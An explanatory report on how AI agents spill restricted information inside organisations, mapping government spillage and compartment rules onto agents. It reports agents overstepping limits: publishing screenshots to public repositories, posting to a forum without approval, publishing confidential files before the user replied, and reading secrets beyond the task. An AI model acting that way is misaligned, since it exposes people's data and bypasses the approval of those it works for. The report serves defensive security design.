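# Containing and cleaning up data spills caused by AI agents inside organisations

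## What a data spill is and where an AI agent keeps information

A data spill happens when information reaches a system or person not approved to hold it. The classic case is a secret document attached to an ordinary email, and the United States government has long had written rules for cleaning up such spills. AI agents have created new ways for spills to happen. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task largely by itself, opening files and sending messages. Corvin (2026) reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

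A spill can happen without information reaching the public. In an invented example, a company gives its sales staff a support agent. The agent uses a service account, a login for software rather than a person, that has far more access than sales work requires. One session runs for 40 turns. In each turn, the model produces an output and the software acts on it. At turn 31, the agent reads a memo about a planned acquisition that only nine people have permission to read. At turn 33, it saves a summary of the memo to long-term memory. At turn 35, it posts a briefing containing some of the same material to a channel of 60 sales staff, none of whom have permission to read the memo.

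This is a spill even though nobody attacked the company, because the service account's technical permissions went beyond what had been approved. Those permissions allowed it to open the memo, so no alarm went off.

### Spills, breaches, leaks and losses

The main official text is CNSS Instruction 1001, the *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's classified computer systems. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), which lists the Pentagon's security policies, still includes it. The instruction covers classified information on an unclassified system and higher-level information on a lower-level system. Less obviously, it also covers information on a system "not accredited to that category", where a category is a restrictive label such as the name of a programme.

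That last clause means a spill can occur between two equally secret projects. The US Department of Defense's information security manual, DoD (2022), gives an example. The department's SIPRNET network carries Secret material, but it is not accredited for some Secret intelligence material that belongs to a restricted programme. Moving that material onto SIPRNET counts as a spill even though the classification levels match.

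Shorter official definitions leave out this case. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training text for the department's staff, describes spillage as information moving from a higher classification or protection level to a lower one. A security officer who knew only that description could see that the company ranks the acquisition memo no higher than the price lists in the sales channel and conclude that nothing had spilled.

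Official definitions have also expanded beyond classified material. The 2015 wording of *spillage*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers only classified information. The 2022 wording of NIST's *contamination* entry adds sensitive but unclassified government information. Texas A&M-CC's *IR-9 Information Spillage Response* (2025), a university's version of a standard federal control, applies the idea to any information on a system not authorised to process it. It also describes spills that people recognise only later, when material they had thought harmless turns out to belong at a higher level.

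These definitions all concern systems, which is too narrow for agents. The company's chat service may be approved for acquisition business, and the nine may have their own channel on it. The problem at turn 35 was that the wrong people received the memo. The DoD manual covers this under a separate term, "compromise", which means disclosure to someone who lacks a clearance, authorised access or a need to know. It treats a spill as a possible compromise until an inquiry decides, although an Air Force addition to the manual counts every spill as an unauthorised disclosure, however quickly it is cleaned up. The main text suits agents better because it distinguishes turn 31, when only software had the memo, from turn 35, when people did.

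"Breach" usually suggests an attacker who gets in and takes something, whereas in a spill the organisation's own people or software put the information in the wrong place. NIST's current main definition of *breach*, however, concerns personal data and does not require an attacker, so an authorised user who looks at personal data for an unauthorised purpose has caused a breach. If the acquisition memo names employees who will lose their jobs, the company may have both a spill and a breach, and the breach can bring its own reporting duties.

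*Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information for DoD and Industry*, a training guide from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, uses "leak" only for intentional disclosures to the media, though it says a spill may also be intentional. *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a job aid from the defence agency DISA, instead calls spillage "a specific kind of leak". The guide's narrower definition of a leak is more practical, because a deliberate disclosure calls for an investigation of a person, while an agent's mistake mostly calls for an investigation of permissions and software.

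A loss, in the DoD manual, is classified information that nobody can locate or account for. In a spill nothing goes missing. The memo still sits in its folder, and the trouble lies in the extra copies. (Commercial "data loss prevention" tools have a confusing name in this respect: they look for information on its way to the wrong place.)

### Levels, compartments, need-to-know and owners

A classification level ranks information by the harm that disclosure would do. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) has three levels: Confidential for expected damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* still gave the order as the source of the rules in August 2026. Companies use looser scales, such as internal, confidential and secret. The executive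 order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals separately. An agent that draws on thirty harmless files for one briefing could produce such a compilation without opening any restricted documents.

A compartment is a named body of information open only to people specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance level. The acquisition memo, with its nine readers, is effectively a compartment, though it isn't called one. In intelligence work, according to the DoD training text, a person needs a Top Secret clearance and separate formal admission to each compartment. Special access programmes work in a similar way, and the Obama administration's order requires agencies to keep the number of them to an absolute minimum. Officials may create one only where a statute requires it, or where the threat is exceptional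 and the ordinary rules for information at that level are not enough. They must also review each programme annually.

Need-to-know is the rule that a person or agent gets information only if the current task requires it. The order makes it one of three conditions for access, alongside a finding that the person is eligible and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The Center for Development of Security Excellence counts cleared co-workers, and even superiors, as unauthorised recipients if they don't need the material. Need-to-know is the only one of the three conditions that applies easily to an agent, which cannot sign anything or pass a background check. An agent's need has to be reassessed more often than an employee's, because an agent's task can change from one request to the next, while an employee's need may last as long as a project. If one of the nine asks an agent to book a flight, the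 agent has no need for the memo, even though the person asking is allowed to read it.

The information owner is the person or office that decides who may hold the information and judges the harm if it spreads. This is a different job from running the system that stores the information. Under Instruction 1001, the owner is told of a suspected spill immediately, joins the inquiry and can set stricter terms for the clean-up. In the example, the owner would be whoever leads the acquisition. Neither the sales manager who uses the agent nor the engineer who maintains it can take that role, because neither is supposed to know what the memo contains.

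### How an agent comes to hold a document

The language model inside an agent produces each output from a stretch of text called the context. The context contains the agent's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has read. The model ordinarily retains nothing between outputs, so the surrounding software reassembles the context and supplies it at each turn.

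To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "post this message". The software carries out the request under the service account and adds the result to the context. The file server checks whether the account has permission, but not whether an acquisition memo is relevant to a sales question. In most set-ups, the server has no information about the question.

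At turn 31, the full text of the memo enters the context. Unless the software shortens the context afterwards, the model processes the memo again at each of the nine remaining turns. If an outside company hosts the model, the memo can leave the organisation nine times during those turns, not counting the summary or the briefing.

Agent state is everything a running agent carries forward: context, summaries, plans, memory and cached computation. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a persistent memory with everything derived from it, a set of tools, and a policy that governs how the agent uses them. The paper follows a private fact through the memory. The fact first appears in a raw conversation, then in a summary, then in numerical form in an index, and it may also enter a user profile. Deleting the original conversation leaves the other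 copies in place. Even after its memory is clean, the agent can use its tools to open the memo again if the service account still allows it.

### Where the copies sit

Text that an agent has read can end up in ten places, both inside and outside the agent state. How long each copy lasts depends on the product and its settings, so the last column describes common arrangements.

| Place | What it may hold after turn 31 | Does it vanish by itself? |
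|---|---|---|
| Context | The memo's full text | Yes, when the session ends, unless the software saves the session for later |
| Compacted summaries | A short version of earlier turns, written to save space | With the session, under the same condition |
| Plans | Task lists and working notes that reflect the memo | With the session, unless the agent wrote them to a file |
| Long-term memory | The summary from turn 33 | No |
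| Cached computation | The model's intermediate results for the memo's text | Usually, within minutes or hours; later if the operator keeps it on disk |
| Search indexes | Numerical fingerprints of passages, often with the passages themselves | No |
| Logs | Tool calls, their results, sometimes the whole context | Only when a retention period runs out |
| The model provider's records | The text sent to the model and its replies | Only when the contract's retention period runs out |
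| Messages already sent | The briefing from turn 35 | No, unless the channel deletes old messages |
| Training data | Transcripts that someone has selected for training a model | No, and a model trained on them may keep some of the content |

Cached computation is the least familiar of these. As a model works through a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each word or piece of a word and uses them when it produces later words. Engineers call the store of these numbers the KV cache, for "keys" and "values". Keeping it means the model doesn't have to work through the same opening text again at every turn. The cache belongs on the list because the model can use it exactly as it would use the memo, even though a person cannot read it as a document.

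Search indexes can also hold spilled information. Many agents search by meaning instead of by exact wording. To allow this, software turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is close to the lists for passages on similar subjects. If the company indexes its agents' memories or its chat channels, the turn-33 summary and the turn-35 briefing get embeddings too, and another employee's agent may retrieve those texts weeks later in answer to an innocent question about next year's plans.

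Closing the session therefore normally deletes only the context and, soon afterwards, the cached computation. The memory entry and the briefing remain, and so do the logs until somebody deletes them or their retention period ends.

### Why a misdirected email is easier

The DoD manual names email as the most common route for spills, and government procedure suits email spills fairly well. Suppose one of the nine had sent the memo to the 60 sales staff by mistake. There would be a copy in the sender's outbox, up to 60 in the recipients' mailboxes, others on phones and laptops, and more in the backups. The manual warns that backup systems, many of which run at night, can spread spilled material widely if nobody acts early. But an administrator can list the places and count the copies, and because every copy contains the same words, searching for a sentence from the memo will find most of them.

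The agent's copies are worded differently from the memo. The summary at turn 33 may give the target company's name and the price in a sentence that appears nowhere in the memo. The briefing at turn 35 may leave out the name but advise the sales staff to hold off on long contracts in a certain region, which gives away part of the plan without quoting it. A search for the memo's wording misses both. People also reword what they read, and a recipient of the email could have passed on its gist, but an agent does this routinely and saves the result where other software will pick it up. Identifying these derived copies is a separate task. A derived copy is any later output made from the spilled material that may still reveal it.

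The Obama administration's classification order requires anyone who paraphrases or summarises classified information to copy the original markings onto the new document and identify themselves, by name or identifier, as the person who applied them. The rule depends on a trained person who knows that the source was restricted. An ordinary agent has no equivalent step, so the summary it saves at turn 33 will not include the nine-person limit unless somebody has built software to attach it.

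## How agents cause spills, and how often

An agent can cause a spill by reading material its task does not need, sending material to the wrong people, saving it in the wrong place, or changing who has access to it. The sales-support agent did the first three with the acquisition memo, without changing any permissions. A person may also change permissions on an agent's advice, and something similar happened at Meta in March 2026.

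The clean-up depends on how the spill happened. An agent that reads too widely leaves copies in its own context and logs, and possibly nowhere else. When an agent sends a message to the wrong people, they learn the information, and no administrator can make them forget it. A permission change may create no copies, but it can expose thousands of original files at once, and the hard part is then finding out who viewed them.

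### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can read more than it needs when it meets an ordinary obstacle. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables stored on the computer, and live passwords leaked. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and access tokens for HR software. The whole file stays in an agent's context, whereas a person looking for one setting would forget most of the rest.

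Surveys suggest that many organisations have seen something similar. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites research by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, 33% said they had accessed inappropriate data, and 32% said they had downloaded such data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that more than half of the organisations it surveyed had seen agents exceed their intended scope. These percentages count organisations, not incidents, so a company with one incident a year counts the same as a company with one a day. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed, which might include the sales agent's reading of the memo, since it set off no alarm.

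### Screenshots in public repositories

The 13,000 or more screenshots that Corvin reported are the clearest case of agents storing information in the wrong place. Corvin's story was based on *PixelLeak*, an investigation that the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026. Glow found the images on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Glow reported "over 300" affected organisations, and Corvin reported 343.

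The cause was that GitHub had no typed command for attaching images to a review. People can attach them through the website, but coding agents work through typed commands. Developers had asked their agents to fix something visible, such as a page layout, and to attach before-and-after screenshots for the colleagues reviewing the change. Because the agents couldn't attach the images, they put them in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and linked to them from the private review.

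Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a private Minesweeper game. In its written reasoning, the agent said that the reviewers had to see the images and that the game's own repository had to contain only the game file. It met both requirements by putting the images in a new public repository. In the passage Glow published, the agent noted that the original repository was private but did not consider that strangers could now open the images.

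Some of those pictures were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the pictures included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client.

The security teams at these companies had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases, images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Automated scanners were also of limited use because they look for text, not images. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

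At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the workaround as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse on later tasks. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Deleting the images would not have been enough, because the agents would have published new ones with their next piece of work.

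Glow sells security products and gains from publicity about leaks, but its central finding is easy to check because the images were public. The figure of 13,000 is a count of what Glow found, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many screenshots agents handled correctly.

### The Meta incident

The technology news site The Information first reported the Meta case, based on internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

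An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) identifies the employee as the person who had asked the question. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. (ITPro reports "over two hours", but The Verge and other outlets report slightly less than two.) Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

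Meta has confirmed only part of this account. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton described the agent as similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and said it had only answered a question. The answer was labelled in a footer as coming from a bot, and Clayton said the employee's reply showed that they knew this. In Clayton's view, the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by checking it.

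The missing approval, the duration and the Sev 1 rating come from The Information's reporting and outlets that followed it. The same coverage includes a Meta employee's claim, repeated by Privacy Guides, that other security problems made the incident more severe. If that is right, the agent's advice was one of several causes.

Meta's defence is partly fair. A person made the change that exposed the data, and a colleague could have given the same bad advice. But the agent did act when it posted the answer, which gave untested advice a wider audience than the engineer had asked for. The Verge pointed out that a human expert might have run more tests before sharing the answer.

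The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* relays a statement that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access to user data. That is reassuring only if Meta's systems recorded who opened what during those two hours. Under the DoD manual's approach, an exposure like this would remain a possible compromise until an inquiry settled the matter.

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Tighter limits on what the agent could read would therefore not have helped. To prevent spills of this kind, an organisation has to control how staff make permission changes, whoever suggests them.

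### How often agents tell the wrong person

Researchers have measured the wrong-recipient route more closely than the others because they can build tests in which they know in advance what the agent should leave out. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, does this for office work. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it may be acceptable to send an employee's salary to the payroll office but not to a colleague at the next desk.

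The benchmark has 125 cases. In each one, a user asks an agent to gather information from simulated email, chat and other office tools and then send something to a particular person. The agent's searches turn up four items that the recipient needs and four that are on the same subject but unsuitable for that recipient. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes a case in which an agent negotiating a software renewal correctly sent the vendor usage figures but also revealed negotiating tactics, budgets and a planned acquisition.

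Fu and colleagues report three numbers for each model:

- Leakage is the share of unsuitable items that appear in the final message.
- The violation rate is the share of cases in which at least one unsuitable item appears.
- Conveyance is the share of needed items that appear.

If an agent includes one unsuitable item out of four, leakage for that case is 25%, but the whole case counts as a violation. This is why violation rates are much higher than leakage. GPT-5, for example, had a violation rate of 27.8% and leakage of 11.2%, which works out at an average of about 1.6 unsuitable items in each message that contained any.

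Violation rates across nine models ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. A Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3 in one place and Grok-4 in another, had both the highest violation rate and the highest leakage (26.7%). DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5, and a model that omits that much will also omit some secrets. Models that conveyed more tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.40), and some conveyed most of what was needed with fairly low leakage.

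The cases divide equally among five directions in which information moves through an organisation. Averaging the nine models' results gives the following picture.

| Direction | Recipient | Cases with a violation | Unsuitable items disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | A superior | 40% | 20% |
| Lateral | A colleague of similar rank | 36% | 16% |
| Diagonal | Someone elsewhere in the organisation | 30% | 15% |
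| External | Someone outside it | 23% | 8% |
| Downward | More junior staff | 21% | 10% |

Agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, apart from junior staff. This makes it harder to protect a compartment, because the people outside it are mostly colleagues. The 60 sales staff are the kind of audience with which these models were less careful. A filter that checks only messages leaving the company would miss most of the problem.

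Obvious remedies had limited benefits. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often overlook the sensitive details in a long document and so omit them by accident. More reasoning effort reduced GPT-5's violations only slightly. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but conveyance also fell, from 93% to 81%. These results are one reason to consider controls outside the model, such as labels that travel with the data.

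How users phrase a request also matters. Asking GPT-5 to be thorough substantially increased its violations, and listing specific sources for it to use nearly doubled them. The second result is weaker evidence against the agent than it seems, because in the published example the user explicitly asks for the unsuitable disclosure, telling the agent to mention to a colleague that managers have discussed putting him on a performance plan.

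### How far to trust the CI-Work figures

Fu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each item appeared in a message. The same model had written the test items and simulated the office tools, so the researchers had three office workers check a sample of its judgements. The model's judgements matched the workers' majority view 88% of the time. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the workers saw a leak that the model had missed, so the true leakage in these cases is probably somewhat higher than the published figures.

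The division into suitable and unsuitable items is less certain. Individual workers agreed with it between 82.5% and 95% of the time, so some "violations" are messages that a reasonable employee might have sent. In a real organisation the information owner would settle such cases, but the benchmark doesn't have one.

CI-Work also scores only the final message, and in its scenarios the user has a right to everything the agent finds. The sales agent would have lost marks only for the briefing at turn 35, not for reading the memo or saving the summary. An agent can therefore get a perfect score even if it saves material to its memory that it should never have opened.

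All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to an agent that a company installs today. Glow's experiment with Opus 5 shows that a newer model can still put information in the wrong place, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### When two agents talk

The agent in CI-Work sends one message, but agents also hold conversations, including with other agents, and each reply is another chance to disclose something. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with 4,410 simulated dialogues. One agent held an average of 147 facts about an invented user, covering matters such as health, money and housing. It contacted a second agent, which played a landlord, psychiatrist or employer, to get something done for that user. The researchers counted how many facts the first agent disclosed that it should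 have withheld from the second.

The paper's headline result is that leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one round to six. The tripling comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which went from 1.6% to 4.9% without privacy instructions. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Most models leaked fastest in the first round or two, so cutting conversations short would not prevent much of the leakage.

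These percentages are not comparable with CI-Work's much higher ones. CI-Work has four unsuitable items per case, while an agent here holds well over a hundred facts, so a few percent can mean several disclosures.

Sharma and colleagues found the same tension between helpfulness and discretion as Fu and colleagues. Models that shared more of the information the task required also shared more unnecessary information. An instruction to protect personal information reduced leakage on average and had almost no effect on task performance, though it made little difference to the Llama models or Qwen3-8B. All seven models that represented the users were fairly small or old open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the secrets were personal, so the study is better evidence that conversation can increase leakage than of how much a company's agents would leak.

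### Cyberhaven's publishing test

The highest rate comes from a test in November 2026 by Cyberhaven, a company that sells data security software. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), Cyberhaven asked agents built on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The source files included board papers and customer data, identified as confidential. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

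Three open-weight models made 57 of those disclosures in 60 runs, and the other two models made 30 in 40 runs. In 16 runs, the open-weight models made entire confidential files public. In other runs, information from the files ended up in new text, which a control that only tracks files would miss. The agents often identified material as confidential during the task and still published it.

Many companies rely on an agent to stop and ask before it does something risky. In 69 of the test's 87 runs with a disclosure, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied. An approval step that depends on the agent to spot the problem and describe it accurately would have done nothing in most of these runs. Publishing software that holds every post until a person releases it would at least have stopped the agents from publishing before anyone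 answered.

Cyberhaven programmed its simulated user to tell agents to use their own judgement. No agent received a clear "no", so the test cannot show how many would have obeyed one. The task also made disclosure more likely, because it put confidential files among the sources and asked for a public report. Human reviewers checked 29 of the runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, but they agreed with the automated classification of the outcome in only 26.

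Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in alarming results. It did not include its own security product in the experiment, so the figures are not evidence that the product works. The 87% is best read as the result of one badly arranged workflow, though a company could easily arrange its work the same way.

### From test results to real spills

These rates measure how often an agent fails once the conditions for a spill exist, not how often spills happen in ordinary use. CI-Work put four unsuitable items in front of the agent in every case, and Cyberhaven placed board papers among the sources for every run. In a real company, many sessions involve nothing restricted, or a recipient who is allowed to see everything, and the share of such sessions varies by company.

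The same benchmark failure rate can lead to very different numbers of spills. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, and its agents fail at GPT-5's benchmark rate of about 28% whenever they hold something that the recipient should not see. The company has about 280 spills a month if that situation arises in one session in ten, but only about three if it arises in one in a thousand. How often it arises depends mainly on how much the agents' accounts can read.

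Collections of real incidents have the opposite weakness, because they can include only cases that somebody noticed and described. The manufacturer whose billing screenshots sat in an employee's personal repository would have reported no incident until Glow got in touch. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, another security vendor, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but not all of them are spills.

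A company can get a better estimate by randomly sampling its own agents' sessions and comparing what each agent read with who received its output. Even this will miss a spill like the manufacturer's if the company samples only sessions it has logged.

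## Deciding what each agent may read: compartments and need-to-know

A company can make spills less likely by restricting what its agents' accounts can open. The US government has long limited what trusted staff may read, and many of its methods also apply to agents.

Government compartments come in two main kinds. Intelligence agencies have controlled access programmes, which include sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Department of Defense and several other departments have special access programmes, which the Pentagon uses to protect advanced technologies and military operations.

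### How a government compartment works

*Controlled Access Programs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows only the Director or the principal deputy to create an intelligence compartment. An agency applying for one must show that there is an exceptional threat, and either that no other way of limiting access would work or that the alternatives carry an unacceptable risk. The Director must also consider whether the restriction could harm planning or operations. A federal statute, *50 U.S.C. § 3091a*, requires the head of an intelligence agency to notify Congress before establishing a compartment.

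Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), only someone who already has access to a programme may nominate another person for it, and nobody may nominate themselves. The nominator explains in writing why the person needs the information. Security staff check the person's clearance and a questionnaire completed within the past year, and a separate official then approves or refuses access. A person who is approved signs an agreement and receives a briefing on what the programme protects and how to protect it.

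The head of an intelligence organisation decides who needs to know sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) allows the head to delegate that decision to a senior intelligence official, who cannot delegate it further. Nobody has a need to know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position". People admitted to a compartment may still seek or share only the information their assignment requires.

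Officials record each admission to a compartment in a central database. They may also limit the compartment to a fixed number of places, called billets, or to named people or positions. In special access programmes that use billets, security staff and system administrators fill billets too. Someone with two roles, such as a reserve officer who also works for a contractor, fills two billets so that officials can end one access without affecting the other.

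Access ends when a reorganisation, a new post or a change in duties removes the need for it. A security officer then debriefs the person, who signs a record of the continuing duty of secrecy. People who need sensitive compartmented information (SCI) for one task can have access for at most 180 days. Their record shows the date when access ends automatically, and any extension needs approval before then. Intelligence compartments can also expire. If the Director or principal deputy does not renew one at its annual review, the information moves to another compartment or loses its special protection.

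### The rule for reading and writing

An access list controls who opens a document, but the sales agent also saved and posted what it had read. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) began developing a mathematical model of computer security that came to cover both reading and writing. The tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents these models as a way to enforce policies on where information may flow.

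In the model, every user, program and storage place has a label, a machine-readable tag that gives a level and a set of compartments. The rule depends on one comparison between labels:

a dominates b if level(a) ≥ level(b) and compartments(a) ⊇ compartments(b)

The symbol ⊇ means "includes all of". An agent may read an item only if the agent's label dominates the item's label. It may write to a place only if that place's label dominates the agent's label.

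In the running example, the memo and the sales channel are both at the confidential level, but only the memo belongs to a compartment. The memo's label is (confidential, {Acquisition}) and the channel's is (confidential, {}), where the empty brackets mean no compartments. The table shows what the rule would have done in two cases, one where the sales agent had the same label as the channel and one where somebody had admitted it to the Acquisition compartment.

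| Step | Agent labelled (confidential, {}) | Agent labelled (confidential, {Acquisition}) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 31: read the memo | Refused, because the agent's label lacks Acquisition | Allowed |
| Turn 33: save a summary to the sales team's agent memory | Allowed, but the agent has nothing from the memo to save | Refused, because the memory's label lacks Acquisition |
| Turn 35: post a briefing to the sales channel | Allowed, but with nothing from the memo in it | Refused, because the channel's label lacks Acquisition |

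An agent labelled (secret, {}) has a higher level than the memo but still cannot read it, because the agent has no compartments. Similarly, a general's rank does not establish a need to know.

The rule compares labels and ignores content, so an agent admitted to the Acquisition compartment could not post even a lunch menu to the sales channel. A cleared officer may write an ordinary email because the government trusts the officer to leave secrets out, but a program could copy secrets into the email without its user noticing. The write rule prevents this, so it suits agents well. When an admitted agent has unrestricted work to do, the company can start a new session with a lower label and an empty context.

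The rule also lets the sales agent write to the acquisition team's folder, even though the agent cannot read it, because the folder's label dominates the agent's. Such writes don't reveal the secret, but they let unreliable material into the folder, so a company may want to forbid them as well.

This only works if the labels are correct. If nobody had put the Acquisition label on the memo, the rule would have allowed all three steps. The worked example keeps the agent's label fixed for the whole session, but software can instead update it as the agent reads.

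### Applying need-to-know to agents

Each agent needs its own identity. The sales agent used a service account that other software may share, so the file server's log might record that the account opened the memo but not which agent used it or for whom. ExecutiveGov's *DOD Establishes Policy to Manage Access to IT Systems* describes a government precedent for giving software an identity, a Pentagon access policy that covers "non-person" entities as well as staff. The two-billet rule is also useful here. An agent that works for both sales and finance should have two identities, so that the company can withdraw one and leave the other working.

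Access should last only as long as the task. The government's automatic end date is worth copying, but its 180-day limit is far too long for an agent that finishes in ten minutes. The company can issue a temporary credential that covers only the records a task needs and expires when the session ends. For a question about one customer's renewal, those records might be the customer's account, the contract and the price list. With that credential, the file server would have refused the request for the memo at turn 31.

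It is hard to know in advance what a task needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil a request, but they acknowledge that this set is often unknown beforehand. Their software, SEAgent, therefore labels agents, tools and databases and applies fixed rules to the routes between them to allow an action, block it or ask the user. It stopped every type of attack in their benchmark tests, while agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it.

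However, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to. Nobody attacked the sales agent or the coding agents that published screenshots. A fixed rule can block an agent's own mistake as well as an attack, but the results don't show how often these rules would block mistakes.

A company can give agents a small default set of files for each type of task and let them ask for more. If sales agents keep asking for the same harmless file, the company can add it to the default. Refusals will sometimes delay legitimate work, but the company can use the records of them to find where the default is too narrow.

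Requests for the memo should go to its information owner. The rule that nominators must already be inside the compartment is sensible for agents. It would stop the sales manager, who isn't one of the nine, from sponsoring the agent, and the ban on self-nomination would stop the agent from sponsoring itself. The owner may also want to control what happens to the memo after the agent is admitted. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* explains that ORCON leaves further distribution to the document's originator.

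Before admitting an agent, the owner should ask who can see its logs. If two engineers who are not among the memo's nine approved readers can see them, the memo in effect has eleven readers. The Pentagon avoids this miscount by giving its system administrators billets, which are counted access slots.

An agent should never automatically inherit everything that its user or service account can open. A safer rule takes only what appears on all of three lists:

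agent's access = what the user may read ∩ what the agent may read ∩ what the task needs

Without the limit on the user, a salesperson could obtain the memo by asking an agent with wider access. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The salesperson needn't intend any harm, although Ji and colleagues treat this as an attack. Without the limit on the agent, one of the nine could open the memo in an assistant the owner never approved. Without the limit on the task, the memo could enter the context while the agent books that person's flight.

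Briefings work less well for AI agents than for people. A company can put a warning in an agent's instructions, but in the CI-Work tests such a warning prevented only some of GPT-5's violations. The software that grants access therefore has to enforce the controls.

Ending an agent's access also differs from debriefing a person. A former officer still remembers the secrets, so the government relies on a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. An agent isn't bound by such an agreement, but the company can delete the agent's context and whatever it saved during the task. If the company only cancels the credential, the summary from turn 33 will remain in the agent's memory.

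### One agent per compartment or one for many

An agent admitted to several compartments can read more, but under the Bell-LaPadula rule it can write to fewer places. Suppose the company has a second compartment, for personnel investigations, with twelve readers, three of whom are among the nine. An agent admitted to both compartments could write only to places reserved for those three people. It couldn't post to the acquisition team's channel, because six of its members have no access to the personnel files. If the company relaxed the write rule to make the agent useful, it would have to rely on the agent's judgement to keep the investigations out of that channel.

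Two separate agents avoid this. Each can write to its whole team, and after a spill the company knows which compartment to investigate. Both agents can run the same software and model, as long as each has its own identity, memory and search index. Separate identities alone would not be enough, because agents that share a memory can retrieve each other's notes.

Some tasks need information from more than one compartment, such as checking whether anyone under investigation is due to join the merged company's management. The government handles a similar need with what ODNI calls portfolios, which give a group of people access to a set of related compartments. For an agent, temporary access to both compartments is safer. Both owners approve the access for one task, only the three people with access to both compartments receive the result, and the company then deletes the agent's state. One compartment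 per agent is the better default, because a permanent agent with access to many would recreate the over-broad service account.

### The 2026 federal notice on AI

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees how agencies handle classified information, issued guidance on AI in March 2026. Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments without the required approval or protection. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government material below the classified levels.

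The notice describes three types of AI system to help agencies decide what to allow:

- An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users.
- A closed system works within a fixed boundary, and its behaviour changes only when developers or administrators change it.
- A one-way system, formally "asymmetric open/closed", takes in outside information but does not use or pass on what its user provides beyond the session or a boundary set by the administrator.

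The one-way type is the most useful of these for a company, but how well it protects information depends on where the boundary is. If the boundary surrounds a single session, the agent cannot carry the memo into long-term memory. If it surrounds the whole company, the agent can post the memo to 60 sales staff and still meet the definition. An owner should ask who is inside the boundary before accepting a supplier's assurance that information will stay within it.

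Agents are also hard to classify as open or closed systems. A fixed model would make the sales agent look closed, but its memory grows with use, which makes it look open. ISOO lists predictable output as a characteristic of closed systems, but many language models give different answers to the same question.

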